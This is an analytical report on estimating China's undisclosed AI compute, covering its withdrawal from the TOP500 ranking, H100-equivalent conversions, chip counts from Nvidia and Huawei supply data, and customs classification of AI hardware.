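# Methods for estimating undisclosed national AI compute

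## What is being estimated, and what China stopped reporting

AI compute is the processing capacity of chips specialised for training and running AI models. Analysts often lack a country's own machine-by-machine reports, so they estimate how much compute it has, and where, from indirect evidence: chip makers' accounts, customs records, smuggling prosecutions, satellite images, electricity statistics and databases of known sites. Most published estimates concern China, which for years kept its leading supercomputers off the TOP500, the best-known international ranking of such machines.

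An estimate that suits one purpose can be useless for another. An official checking whether chip export controls are working needs a national total. Someone planning a halt, meaning a coordinated emergency stop of AI training or operation, must reach the relevant chips, so they need to know where those chips are.

### Four questions that look like one

"How much AI compute does the country have?" tends to combine four questions: how many chips there are, where they are, who controls them, and what they are running. Evidence that answers one may not help answer the others.

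Suppose a hypothetical country makes no AI chips and buys them all from one foreign supplier. The supplier's accounts show 10,000 chips sold there, and customs data match to within a few hundred, so the total is accurate to within a few percent. But the supplier sold the chips to three server assemblers, who put eight in each server and resold the 1,250 servers to about sixty customers. Satellite images show one new data center near the capital, with enough power for perhaps 4,000 chips. The other 6,000 would fill 750 servers, which could be in university basements, rented parts of older data centers, or a warehouse, still in their boxes. A more precise sales count wouldn't help locate them, because the sales and customs records don't track the chips after the assemblers resell them.

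Control is also a separate matter. Suppose a bank owns the building near the capital, a cloud company owns the servers, and a foreign AI developer rents them by the month. The bank can cut the power, but the developer decides from another country what the chips do. The same servers might also train a new model one day and answer customers' questions the next, with no change in the invoices or in overhead images.

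A national estimate usually covers the in-country stock, which is all AI chips physically inside a country, whoever owns them. In the example, this stock includes the chips that the foreign developer rents and excludes any that the country's own companies rent abroad. A country's developers may therefore have access to more or less compute than the in-country stock provides.

### One unit for unlike chips

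A count of 10,000 chips says little until one knows which chips. Analysts therefore convert everything into H100-equivalents (H100e), after the H100, an AI chip from the American company Nvidia. A chip's value in H100e is its peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by the H100's, which is about 1.98 × 10^15. (That figure leaves out sparsity, a trick that skips zeros and doubles the advertised speed.)

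The "8-bit" matters because the same chip does more operations per second when it uses a shorter number format. FP64 uses 64 bits per number, FP16 uses 16 and FP8 uses 8, and longer formats carry more digits. Traditional supercomputing works in 64 bits, as TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) explain, while newer hardware also handles 32, 16 and 8. AI models tolerate the short formats well, so AI chips are built mainly for them.

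One exaflops (EFLOPS) is a billion billion floating-point operations per second, but exaflops figures can't be meaningfully compared without knowing the number format. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Exascale Supercomputers* made this point about early reports of Chinese machines, noting that FP64 is the common standard in the field and that a processor runs faster at lower precision. The same caution applies to China's official compute totals.

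The LX2, the processor in the Shenzhen supercomputer LineShine, illustrates the conversion. In *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*, Jack Dongarra (2026), a TOP500 co-founder at the University of Tennessee, puts one LX2 at 60.3 trillion operations per second in FP64, 120.6 trillion in FP32 and 241.2 trillion in FP16. For 8-bit integers, he gives only the speed of a two-chip node, 1,920 trillion operations per second, which is 960 trillion, or 9.6 × 10^14, per chip. Dividing that by the H100's 1.98 × 10^15 gives 0.48, so one LX2 counts as roughly half an H100.

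The 960 trillion figure is doubtful. Each earlier step down in precision doubles the LX2's speed, but the last, from 16 bits to 8, quadruples it, and Dongarra doesn't explain why. If this is an error and the speed only doubles, the chip performs 482 trillion operations per second, or 0.24 H100e. An estimate that relies on one line of a data sheet can therefore be off by a factor of two, even if the number of chips is known.

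H100e also ignores memory and the network between chips, so it measures the most a group of chips could do. Memory and networking can greatly limit actual performance. On HPCG, a test that depends more on moving data than on arithmetic, LineShine reached 22 petaflops (0.022 exaflops), about 1 percent of its score on the test that decides the TOP500.

### How the TOP500 works, and what stopped when

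The TOP500 has come out twice a year since 1993, and participation is voluntary. To be listed, an operator runs a benchmark called Linpack (HPL) and submits the result through the list's website, as Dongarra explained to the South China Morning Post in *No sign of China’s new supercomputers among world’s Top500*. Linpack has the machine solve a very large system of linear equations in FP64. LineShine's run used a matrix with about 37.6 million rows. A typical entry gives the site, manufacturer, processors, number of cores, speed and often the electrical power. For the machines it covers, the list gives analysts a measured speed, an address and an operator, which is more than most indirect methods provide.

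Chinese operators used to be keen participants. A Chinese machine first took the top place in 2010. Tianhe-2A in Guangzhou led from 2013 to 2015, and Sunway TaihuLight in Wuxi led in 2016 and 2017.

Accounts of the withdrawal give different years, mostly because they refer to different machines. Fortune (2026) mentions 2017 because it was the last year before 2026 in which a Chinese machine led, not because of any change in submissions.

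The earliest reported withholding was in June 2019. According to the South China Morning Post's *China ‘has decided not to fan the flames on supercomputing rivalry’*, Chinese decision makers kept the newest Shuguang supercomputers, in Beijing, off that month's Top500 list to avoid aggravating the trade dispute with the United States. The paper's anonymous sources put the machines above 200 petaflops, against 148.6 for the American leader, Summit. Data Center Dynamics (2021) later relayed a compatible account from the trade publication HPCwire, in which two systems had provisional entries in 2019, at about 260 and 315 petaflops, but disappeared from the list before publication. It is unclear whether these were the Shuguang machines. If the aim was to avoid American sanctions, it failed, since within days of the June list the US Commerce Department put five Chinese supercomputing developers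 on its Entity List, which effectively bars them from buying American technology.

In 2019 China was holding back its best systems from the TOP500 but still adding lesser ones. The list counted 227 Chinese systems in November, up from 219 six months earlier.

By 2021, the machines China had not reported included the first two in the world to pass an exaflops in FP64, if the reports about them are right. This is presumably why Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* dates the end of submissions for the fastest systems to around 2021, although the 2019 reports suggest that China began withholding systems earlier.

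TOP500's *ORNL's Frontier First to Break the Exaflop Ceiling* (2022) reported that China still had 173 systems on the May 2022 list, more than any other country, while the United States had 126. That same week, a Chinese scientist involved with the project told the South China Morning Post, in *China's supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*, that the supply of data to the TOP500 had "halted indefinitely". He blamed trade frictions. By then the United States had blacklisted at least 12 Chinese entities connected with supercomputing. The scientist is a single anonymous source, and Zhou Yu, a geographer at Vassar College, cautioned in the same newspaper that some universities were still sending data to ranking bodies and that outsiders could not tell whether an order had come from the top.

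The later counts mostly support the scientist's account. TOP500's *ORNL’s Exaflop Machine Frontier Keeps Top Spot* (2022) listed 162 Chinese systems in November 2022. insideHPC's *TOP500 at SC24* (2024) reported 63 in November 2024, down from 80 on the previous list. TOP500's own commentary, reproduced in GIXtools' *El Capitan bumps Frontier to claim world’s fastest supercomputer title*, noted that China had introduced no new machines on either list that year. When a country stops submitting, its old entries stay on the list until newer machines push them below five-hundredth place, so one would expect a long decline like this. The 173 systems listed in May 2022 were largely left over from earlier years.

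*China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026), a Reuters report in The Standard, gives another date, 2023, for when China stopped submitting systems. China may well have continued to submit a few routine systems until then. The most defensible chronology is that China began to withhold its flagship systems in 2019, kept its exascale machines off the list from 2021, and let most other submissions lapse in 2022 or 2023.

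### How the missing machines became known

Much of what outsiders learned about the unlisted systems came from the scientists who used them. Teams competing for the Gordon Bell Prize, which rewards outstanding scientific computing on large machines, have to write up what they ran. In November 2021 The Next Platform, a trade publication, reported that two Chinese exascale systems had produced their Linpack results that March, and that Chinese teams had then confirmed the machines' existence through Gordon Bell submissions rather than the TOP500. The systems were Sunway OceanLight, from the supercomputing centre in Wuxi, and Tianhe-3, from the centre in Tianjin.

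The machines' speeds were less certain than their existence. The first reports put both at about 1.3 exaflops peak and 1.05 sustained. Within weeks David Kahaner, founder of the Asian Technology Information Program, told a conference that Tianhe-3 had reached 1.3 sustained, a figure he had heard two days earlier. Data Center Dynamics attributed the rise to the machine having been completed since the first reports. A prize paper doesn't settle the speeds, because it describes applications that the team chose to show, and The Next Platform called the selection cherry-picked.

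The case of OceanLight and Tianhe-3 reverses the invented example above in one respect, because outsiders knew which state centres were behind the machines, and even some of the programs that ran on them, but had no verified speed. Dongarra told the South China Morning Post in 2022 that their performance "remains a mystery". He has also told Ling, a reporter for the same newspaper, that three exascale machines might already be running in China. In 2024 he went further in an interview with the Wall Street Journal, and Tom's Hardware's *Supercomputing icon warns that China could have the world's fastest supercomputers* quotes him as saying that the Chinese "have machines that are faster". He has unusually good contacts and had read the papers, but no benchmark run supported these judgements.

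According to Tom's Hardware, Dongarra has said for years that Chinese researchers told him they weren't permitted to submit results. Laboratory heads in the United States, Japan and Europe mostly told The Next Platform that China's reasons for withholding results were political. New American restrictions affected both Chinese exascale projects in April 2021, a month after the benchmark runs. Some of The Next Platform's sources instead suspected vanity, because the American machine Frontier seemed about to overtake both systems and a Chinese lead would have been brief. Fear of sanctions seems the better supported explanation, but no Chinese official has confirmed it in any of these accounts.

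China also publishes its own ranking, the Top 100, but it did not fill the gap. Tom's Hardware's *China releases Top 100 supercomputer list for 2024* found that the 2024 edition contained no exascale machine and no new systems. The first-place machine had 160,000 processors and scored 620 petaflops, enough for fifth place on the TOP500 of the time. It was listed only under a label that insideHPC (2025) translated as "Supercomputing center host system". Tianhe-2A came sixth, with 61.4 petaflops, and Data Center Dynamics describes another entry as an unnamed system at a network company. The unnamed entries give a speed but little information about where the machine is. According to insideHPC, the usual explanation for the omissions is again fear of provoking more sanctions. Publishing in a domestic list offers no protection from that, since American officials can translate it.

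### LineShine and the return of June 2026

On 23 June 2026, LineShine, a previously unlisted Chinese machine at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, entered the TOP500 supercomputer ranking in first place. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports that it reached 2.198 exaflops on the Linpack benchmark, against 1.809 for the American machine El Capitan. LineShine draws about 42 megawatts. It uses only Chinese-designed general-purpose processors (CPUs), with no graphics processors or other accelerators, and is the first CPU-only machine to pass two exaflops.

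Outsiders knew the machine's likely site about seven years before they had a measured speed for it. In 2019 the South China Morning Post named the Shenzhen centre as one of three due to get an exascale machine, and in 2021 Kahaner spoke of a two-exaflops system planned there, though with different processors.

LineShine came only fourth on a second benchmark, HPL-MxP. This test is closer to AI work because it lets a machine do much of its arithmetic in short number formats and then correct the result to 64-bit accuracy. LineShine reached 7.92 exaflops, 3.6 times its Linpack score, while El Capitan reached 16.7. SoftBank's CHIE-4, a smaller Japanese machine with recent Nvidia AI chips, reached 0.135 exaflops on Linpack and 3.3 on HPL-MxP. LineShine is therefore 16 times as fast as CHIE-4 on Linpack but only 2.4 times as fast on HPL-MxP.

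The world's top-ranked supercomputer is modest when measured in H100-equivalents (H100e). Dongarra reports 22,680 nodes, which is consistent with the core count in the TOP500 entry. At two chips per node, that makes 45,360 chips. Each chip is worth 0.48 H100e, so the total is about 22,000 H100e, or 11,000 if the 8-bit speed is an error, which it may be.

Addison Snell, who heads the analyst firm Intersect360 Research, told Reuters that he was surprised by the submission but not by the speed. Most experts in that report thought China wanted recognition for its chip design. Tom's Hardware adds that a wholly domestic machine leaves Washington no foreign supplier to cut off. Both readings fit a decision about one machine better than a general return to disclosure, and the next list, in November 2026, supports that. LineShine still led, the top ten had not changed, and TOP500 (2026) noted that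 no other big system from China had appeared. China ranked seventh among countries, with 18 systems against 163 for the United States, according to Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026).

### What a complete list would still have missed

Even if every Chinese supercomputing centre had kept reporting, the TOP500 list would still be a poor guide to AI compute. Most of that compute belongs to companies whose customers want AI work done, and these companies have no reason to run Linpack for a ranking. Linpack measures performance in FP64, the number format that matters least for AI work.

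Most cloud companies don't submit their machines to the TOP500 ranking, Reuters noted. Microsoft is a partial exception, with its H100-based Eagle system in seventh place at 561 petaflops. Reuters cited a 2025 study by Konstantin Pilz, James Sanders, Robi Rahman and Lennart Heim, which found that xAI's Colossus cluster was probably already more powerful than El Capitan. Jimmy Goodrich, of the University of California's Institute for Global Conflict and Cooperation, told Reuters that LineShine would not make the top five if the big cloud companies submitted their machines.

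ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI was tracking 96 large AI data centers with a combined 15.8 million H100e. LineShine's 22,000 H100e is about 1 percent of the 2.12 million at the two largest sites. The TOP500's organisers acknowledge the gap, citing an estimate that five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Only 27 new systems joined the November list, the fewest ever, in a year of record demand for hardware. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) concluded that most new hardware never reaches the ranking.

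China's withdrawal therefore deprived estimators of AI compute of less information than the headlines suggest. It hid the speed of a few large scientific machines whose locations were fairly well known. Most of the clusters that Chinese companies build for AI would have been missing from the list anyway, and counting them has to start with the chips that went into them.

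## Counting chips from company records and factory output

Every AI chip in China got there in one of three ways: a foreign company sold it lawfully, a smuggler brought it in, or a Chinese company made it. A supply-side count adds up these flows over several years and subtracts the chips that their owners have since scrapped:

*in-country stock = lawful imports + domestic production + smuggled chips − retirements*

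Lawful imports are the easiest to count because the sellers are publicly traded companies that must report their revenue. Domestic production is harder to count because Huawei, by far the largest Chinese maker of AI chips, isn't publicly traded and publishes no sales figures for its AI chips.

### From revenue to chips

Nvidia sells most of the world's AI chips but doesn't regularly publish how many of each model it ships, so Epoch AI estimates shipments from revenue for its chip sales data. It starts with Nvidia's quarterly "compute" revenue, which covers chips, the servers around them and a little software and cloud rental. It subtracts 1 to 5 percent for the software and rental, splits the rest among chip models according to what Nvidia's executives have told investors, and divides each model's share by an estimated price.

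The number of H20 chips sold can be estimated by dividing revenue by price. Nvidia designed the H20, a weakened chip, for China after the United States tightened its export rules in October 2023. In the fiscal year to January 2025, the H20 brought in about 13 percent of Nvidia's $102.3 billion in compute revenue, or $13.3 billion. At Epoch AI's central price estimate of about $12,200, that makes 1.09 million chips. Another $4.6 billion of sales in spring 2025, at about $11,400 per chip, adds 400,000, for a total of roughly 1.5 million. Price is the least certain input. Epoch AI's range for 2024 is $10,000 to $15,000, which would put the first year's count between 890,000 and 1.33 million.

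Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave analysts a rare chance to test the method when he disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million newer Blackwell chips by October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million, and its larger error was the Blackwell figure, which was 15 percent too low. Estimates that don't start from reported revenue can be much less accurate. In early January 2026, Epoch AI estimated, largely from evidence about data centers, that Amazon had 2.5 million of its own Trainium2 chips. A month later, Amazon put the number at 1.4 million.

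Nvidia's breakdown of revenue by territory does not reliably show how many chips reach China, because it records the direct customer, which is often a server maker such as Dell or Supermicro that resells the chips inside finished machines. A chip that Nvidia bills to a company in Taiwan can end up in Texas or in Shanghai. Counting every H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, as Chinese can also overstate China's total. In the last quarter of H20 sales, Nvidia sold about $500 million worth to a customer outside China, according to Epoch AI's data on chip owners.

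For chips that Nvidia designed for China, the model name indicates the destination better than the invoice does. This is clearest for the H20. Nvidia never reported separate revenue for the H20's predecessors, the A800 and H800, so Epoch AI infers their numbers from China's share of data center sales at the time, about 19 percent. Nvidia sold the older A100 worldwide, and Epoch AI can say only that Chinese customers probably bought between 10 and 20 percent of the total. Nvidia's accounts also include smuggled chips, but list them as sales to other buyers.

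### ChinaTalk's count, line by line

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by the newsletter ChinaTalk in April 2026, is the fullest public attempt to estimate China's total compute. It takes its figures for lawful imports and Huawei chips from Epoch AI and adds estimates for the smaller Chinese makers. Its rounded figures for chips inside China are as follows.

| Line | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
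| Nvidia A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI250X and MI308X | 35,500 | 22,000 |
| Lawful imports, subtotal | | about 460,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 202,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 499,000 |
| Alibaba (T-Head) | 470,000 | 70,500 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 |
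| Baidu (Kunlunxin) | 200,000 | 25,800 |
| Enflame, Iluvatar, MetaX, Moore Threads, Biren | 195,000 | 36,700 |
| Domestic production, subtotal | | about 904,000 |
| Smuggled chips | | about 452,000 |
| In-country total | | about 1.8 million |

The H20 makes up three-quarters of the lawfully imported chips but less than half of their total H100e, while the H800 makes up 6 percent of the chips and a quarter of the H100e. The H20's low rating is somewhat misleading because the chip has plenty of fast memory, even though it does arithmetic at about 15 percent of the H200's speed. ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at running finished models for users. For anyone planning to halt AI services rather than training, finding those 1.5 million chips would be more urgent than their 224,000 H100e suggests.

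ChinaTalk's 90% interval for legally imported chips is 395,000 to 570,000 H100e, and most of that uncertainty comes from the A100. A smaller part comes from AMD's MI308X, since ChinaTalk counts 32,500 of them but Epoch AI says in its methodology notes that it is unclear whether AMD ever shipped the model in volume. The interval for domestic chips is 560,000 to 1.1 million. The interval for smuggled chips is the widest, at 193,500 to 1.345 million, because it comes from Monte Carlo simulations based on scattered reports and court cases instead of company accounts.

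ChinaTalk's headline estimate of 2.8 million H100e includes about 1.03 million (600,000 to 1.8 million) that Chinese companies rent abroad, mainly in Southeast Asia. Without the rented chips, the estimate is 1.8 million. The largest uncertainty in the rented total is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, uses through the American company Oracle. Adding the rented chips to China's in-country stock would count them twice in any world total, and Chinese officials ordering a halt could not physically shut them down.

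The headline interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million is almost exactly what results from adding the four lower ends and the four upper ends, which assumes that every line is wrong in the same direction. For the three in-country lines, the same addition gives 1.15 to 3.0 million. If their errors are independent, combining them as the square root of the sum of squares gives roughly 1.4 to 2.7 million. That range is still wide, and most of the upward uncertainty comes from smuggling.

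Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a page that collects its work on the subject, gives a figure consistent with this total. Its median estimate for smuggled chips is 660,000 H100e, which it calls roughly a third of China's total compute, so the total must be about 2 million. ChinaTalk's sum also comes to 2.0 million if 660,000 replaces its own figure of 452,000 for smuggled chips. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because ChinaTalk took its figures for lawful imports and Huawei chips from Epoch AI, so any mistake in them would affect both totals.

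ChinaTalk does not subtract chips that have failed. Epoch AI puts a typical lifespan at three to six years, which allows a rough bound on these losses. The A100s and their AMD counterparts, which Chinese buyers could lawfully get until October 2022, come to about 63,000 H100e. If all of them had failed by the end of 2025, the in-country total would fall by 3.5 percent. By late 2026 the A800s and H800s are also more than three years old, and losing every chip in both groups would remove 218,000 H100e, or 12 percent. The real loss is probably well below that, since owners who can't easily buy replacements have a strong reason to keep old chips running.

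### From wafers to finished chips

Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e in the domestic line. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* noted that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI compute, at least on paper. Analysts have no usable sales records for Huawei, so they estimate its output from what its factories and suppliers can make.

A chip factory prints many copies of a circuit on a disc of silicon, the wafer, and cuts it into pieces called dies. Some dies have defects, and the share that work is the yield. A packaging plant then joins the good dies to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies that sit right beside the processor and feed it data. Some packages fail as well. The number of finished chips depends on whichever part runs out first:

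*finished chips = packaging yield × the smaller of (good logic dies ÷ dies per chip) and (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip)*

Huawei's Ascend 910C needs two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each and eight memory stacks. Roughly 80 such dies fit on a standard 300-millimetre wafer, so if a factory uses 1,000 wafers a month for the 910C, it makes 960,000 dies a year. At a yield of 50 percent, 480,000 of those dies are good, enough for 240,000 chips or about 184,000 H100e, before packaging losses. At 30 percent the result is 144,000 chips, and at 90 percent it is 432,000. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reported yields below 50 percent for SMIC, China's leading contract chip maker, and 90 percent for Taiwan's TSMC. Neither company publishes its yield for Ascend dies, and this unknown alone can change the estimate by a factor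 of two or three.

Yield also depends heavily on die size, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI's study of whether Huawei can catch up with Nvidia gives an example: if 70 percent of 137-square-millimetre dies work, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work at the same defect density. By the same rule, about 18 percent of the 910C's dies would work. Huawei's newer Ascend 950 uses two dies of about 400 square millimetres. Of these, 35 percent would work, and more of them fit on a wafer, so each wafer would yield about 50 good dies instead of 14. An analyst who applied the 910C's output per wafer to the Ascend 950 would therefore count fewer than a third of the chips, though each Ascend 950 is worth only about 0.5 H100e, compared with 0.77 for a 910C.

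### The dies from Taiwan and the memory from Korea

The best-known estimate of Huawei's output using this method is from the research firm SemiAnalysis. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and forecast that it would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 of the more powerful 910C. They also found that Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, in violation of export controls.

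That stock of dies makes it difficult to tell how much China can manufacture by itself. A 910B uses one die and a 910C uses two, so the shipments for both years needed about 2 million dies, or 2.5 million if a fifth of the packages failed. TSMC's dies could have covered all of them. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, raises the possibility that SMIC made few or none of the Ascends. It cites Huawei's roadmap, on which the chips for 2026 are weaker than the 910C, as a sign of trouble in the domestic factories. Patel and colleagues disagree. They estimate that SMIC would have capacity for 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025, and that a single-digit percentage of that would be enough for more than a million Ascend dies. With 80 dies per wafer and a 50 percent yield, 5 percent of the capacity gives about 1.1 million dies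 a year, so their claim holds unless the yield is far lower.

Both sides could be right about their own part of the process, because memory limited production more tightly than logic dies did. Patel and colleagues count 13 million HBM stacks that China obtained from abroad. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them directly, including 7 million in the month between the announcement of American controls on 2 December 2024 and the date when companies had to comply. At eight stacks per chip, the 13 million stacks are enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. For 2026, they expected CXMT, China's main memory maker, to produce about 2 million stacks, enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 chips. They thought Huawei could make more than 5 million chips with unlimited memory.

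Estimates of how long the foreign stock will last depend on assumptions that outsiders can hardly check. Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent of the 13 million stacks went to Huawei and that 80 percent of packages work. Under those assumptions, Huawei's production in late 2024 and 2025 used 7.6 million stacks, and the remaining 2.8 million could supply another 280,000 910Cs. If 90 percent of packages work, Huawei has wasted less memory so far and will waste less of what remains, so the stock could supply another 410,000. At 70 percent, it could supply only 150,000. The 70 and 90 percent cases differ by about 200,000 H100e, nearly the combined compute of all the H20s that China bought.

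### How many Ascends?

Estimates of Huawei's AI chip output for 2025 have differed by a factor of four. The US Commerce Department said 200,000, people familiar with Huawei's plans said 300,000 to 400,000, and the brokerage Bernstein expected 700,000. Epoch AI estimated 800,000, relying mainly on SemiAnalysis because its work was the most detailed. If all 200,000 chips in the Commerce figure were 910Cs, they would equal about 154,000 H100e, compared with 530,000 for Epoch AI's estimate. The gap equals a fifth of the total compute in China. Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips from a wholly Chinese supply chain, which would explain much of the gap.

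The estimates have risen as evidence accumulated. In July 2025, Blablová and Rahman, writing for Epoch AI, used 200,000 Ascend chips for 2024 and a target of 400,000 for 2025. Epoch AI's later figures are about 450,000 for 2024 and 800,000 for 2025. In December 2025, McGuire used 400,000 as his central estimate for that year and 800,000 as a deliberately aggressive one. He cited SemiAnalysis for only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025, but its September analysis gave 805,000. That analysis did forecast a number close to the one McGuire cited, but for 2026 and with Chinese memory alone.

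For 2026, Epoch AI's median is 1.5 million Ascends, worth 880,000 H100e. The estimate has four parts, which differ by the source of the memory:

- 750,000 chips of a new type, the 950PR, with slower memory that isn't HBM
- 430,000 910Cs with what is left of the foreign stock and HBM smuggled in 2025
- 240,000 of the 950DT with Chinese HBM
- 80,000 more of the 950DT with smuggled HBM

The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM are close to what Patel and colleagues had forecast a year earlier, but they didn't foresee the 950PR. They had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models, but Huawei designed the 950PR around it, for the stage of a model's work that depends least on memory speed. The accuracy of a forecast from factory output therefore depends on correctly predicting the next chip design.

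The amount of smuggled high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the least certain part of the estimate. Epoch AI used the monthly revenue of CoAsia and Faraday, two Samsung distributors that allegedly diverted HBM to China. It attributed revenue above their normal level to smuggling and converted it to gigabytes at an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte. Epoch AI calls the result speculative.

Huawei's expected revenue provides another check, but it fits the estimate of 1.5 million Ascends less well. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, the company was aiming for about 750,000 950PRs in 2026. Dividing the $12 billion by all 1.5 million Ascends gives $8,000 per chip, compared with around $16,000 for the 910B and the roughly $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for the 950DT. Huawei may put many chips into its own cloud without booking a sale, or the 950PR may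 be cheap, but the 1.5 million estimate may also be too high. A Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million units supports the estimate.

### Annual reports, prospectuses and private companies

The smaller Chinese chipmakers are easier to count when they are publicly listed. Cambricon, listed in Shanghai since 2020, reported selling 117,436 chips of all kinds in 2025. Some were tiny chips for use outside data centers, and Epoch AI uses their price to estimate how many to subtract. In 2024 Cambricon sold about 13,900 of them for 6.54 million yuan, or 471 yuan each. At that price, the 3.39 million yuan they brought in during 2025 equals about 7,200 chips. Subtracting these leaves about 110,000 of Cambricon's main AI chip, the Siyuan 590, at an average of 58,760 yuan each, just under the market price of 60,000 to 80,000 yuan given in press reports.

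Including some 25,000 from 2024, the total is 135,000 AI chips, whereas ChinaTalk gives 170,000. Older models that Epoch AI leaves out may account for part of the difference. At 0.26 H100e each, the 35,000 additional chips come to about 9,000 H100e, only half a percent of the national total.

ChinaTalk expects several other makers to go public soon and their prospectuses to give clearer figures for revenue and shipments. These figures would help most with the small firms, for which public data are thin. But all the makers in the count other than Huawei and Cambricon add up to only 160,000 H100e, and doubling that would raise the in-country total by 9 percent. Alibaba and Baidu also use chips from their own design units, and these internal transfers don't appear as sales in each group's consolidated accounts.

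A prospectus can be more useful if it comes from a company that owns chips. When the American cloud company CoreWeave prepared to list in 2025, it disclosed having 53,000 AI chips and 70 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, and 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts a year later. From the increase, Epoch AI calculated about 1,470 watts of IT power per added chip, which matched an independent calculation from server specifications. It could then estimate later purchases from the power capacity that CoreWeave reported each quarter. With a similar document from a Chinese cloud company, analysts would know how many chips that company owns, but not necessarily which buildings hold them.

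Public data currently name few of the Chinese companies that own AI chips. Epoch AI's data on chip owners list Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle separately, but assign all of China's lawful Nvidia chips and all Ascends to Chinese customers as a group. Sellers' accounts sometimes help identify buyers. Cambricon reported that one unnamed customer made up 79.1 percent of its revenue in 2024. Many observers take this to be ByteDance, and separate reporting said ByteDance bought about 20,000 Siyuan 590s that year, 80 percent of the total. ByteDance is private, so it doesn't have to publish the accounts that publicly listed rivals such as Alibaba and Tencent do. Someone organising a halt could use this information to work out which company to contact, but would still have to ask it where the chips are.

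Capital spending, the money that companies put into buildings and equipment, offers a looser check. Epoch AI used it to adjust its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's data center output. A constant share of 11 percent would have meant that chips made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending in 2025, which seemed wrong during an AI boom, so Epoch AI raised the share to about 13 percent. This check works for Meta and Microsoft because they buy mostly from Nvidia. It is less reliable for Chinese companies, which buy from several makers at very different prices. A billion dollars bought about 12,000 H100e when spent on H20s at 2024 prices, but about 30,000 when spent on Siyuan 590s in 2025.

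Companies' spending gives some indication of scale. American cloud companies invest about seven times as much in AI data centers as their Chinese competitors, according to McGuire, and Goldman Sachs expects the ratio to reach nine by 2027. McGuire concludes that Chinese companies spend little because they can't get enough chips. But the figures don't show how much of the money goes into chips or which country it goes to.

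### What 2026 adds

ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million H100e is for roughly the end of 2025. Huawei's expected production for 2026 would raise the total to about 2.7 million, before accounting for any retirements or new smuggling. Cambricon is aiming for 500,000 chips in 2026, according to Epoch AI's account of a Bloomberg report. Those chips would add another 130,000 H100e at the Siyuan 590's rating.

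Lawful imports could change the total faster than any Chinese factory. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, an H100 with more memory, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering licences case by case for chips up to the level of the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) that the rule could permit exports of up to one million chips. Each counts as about one H100e, so a million would raise the stock from 2.7 million to 3.7 million H100e. McGuire's scenario had assumed three million.

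However, licensed chips may not be delivered. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had shipped no H200s to China under the new rule by the end of its fiscal quarter in January 2026. In April, ChinaTalk left pending orders out of its count because they seemed to be in "regulatory limbo". Until Nvidia reports H200 revenue from China, China's lawful purchases for 2026 could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than twice the total of all its earlier lawful purchases.

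## Customs and trade records

Customs agencies normally record chips that cross a border, whoever sold them. Analysts can use these records to follow AI hardware after it passes to a server assembler, where the chip maker's accounts usually stop.

Customs records come from the declarations that importers and exporters file for each consignment. Each declaration gives the goods' commodity code, value, weight and country of origin, and the countries they leave and enter. Many also name the shipper (the sender) and the consignee (the recipient), and describe the goods in a line of text.

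Analysts use customs declarations in two forms. National statistics total them by product code, partner country and month, so they cover all declared trade but don't identify companies. Shipment-level records are the individual entries. Data firms such as ImportGenius obtain them from countries that release them, then sell them to subscribers. These records identify companies and sometimes products, but coverage is patchy, so a shipment may be missing because the data firm didn't obtain the record.

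### Why no code isolates AI chips

Nearly every country classifies goods by the Harmonized System (HS), in which the first four digits of a code give a broad heading and the next two give a subheading. AI hardware falls under at least three subheadings, depending on how much of the computer is assembled.

| Subheading | AI hardware it covers | What else it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 8542.31, processors and controllers | Bare AI chips | Processors for phones, cars and laptops |
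| 8473.30, parts of computers | Accelerator boards | Motherboards, memory modules, gaming cards |
| 8471.50, processing units | Complete AI servers | Ordinary servers, desktop computers without screens |

Nvidia's products typically fall under customs code 8473.30, according to the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce (2025), which adds that the codes alone can't clearly separate AI servers from basic laptops. This holds for the four-digit heading, 8471, which covers both, but laptops have their own six-digit code, 8471.30. Ordinary servers are harder to separate from AI servers because both fall under 8471.50.

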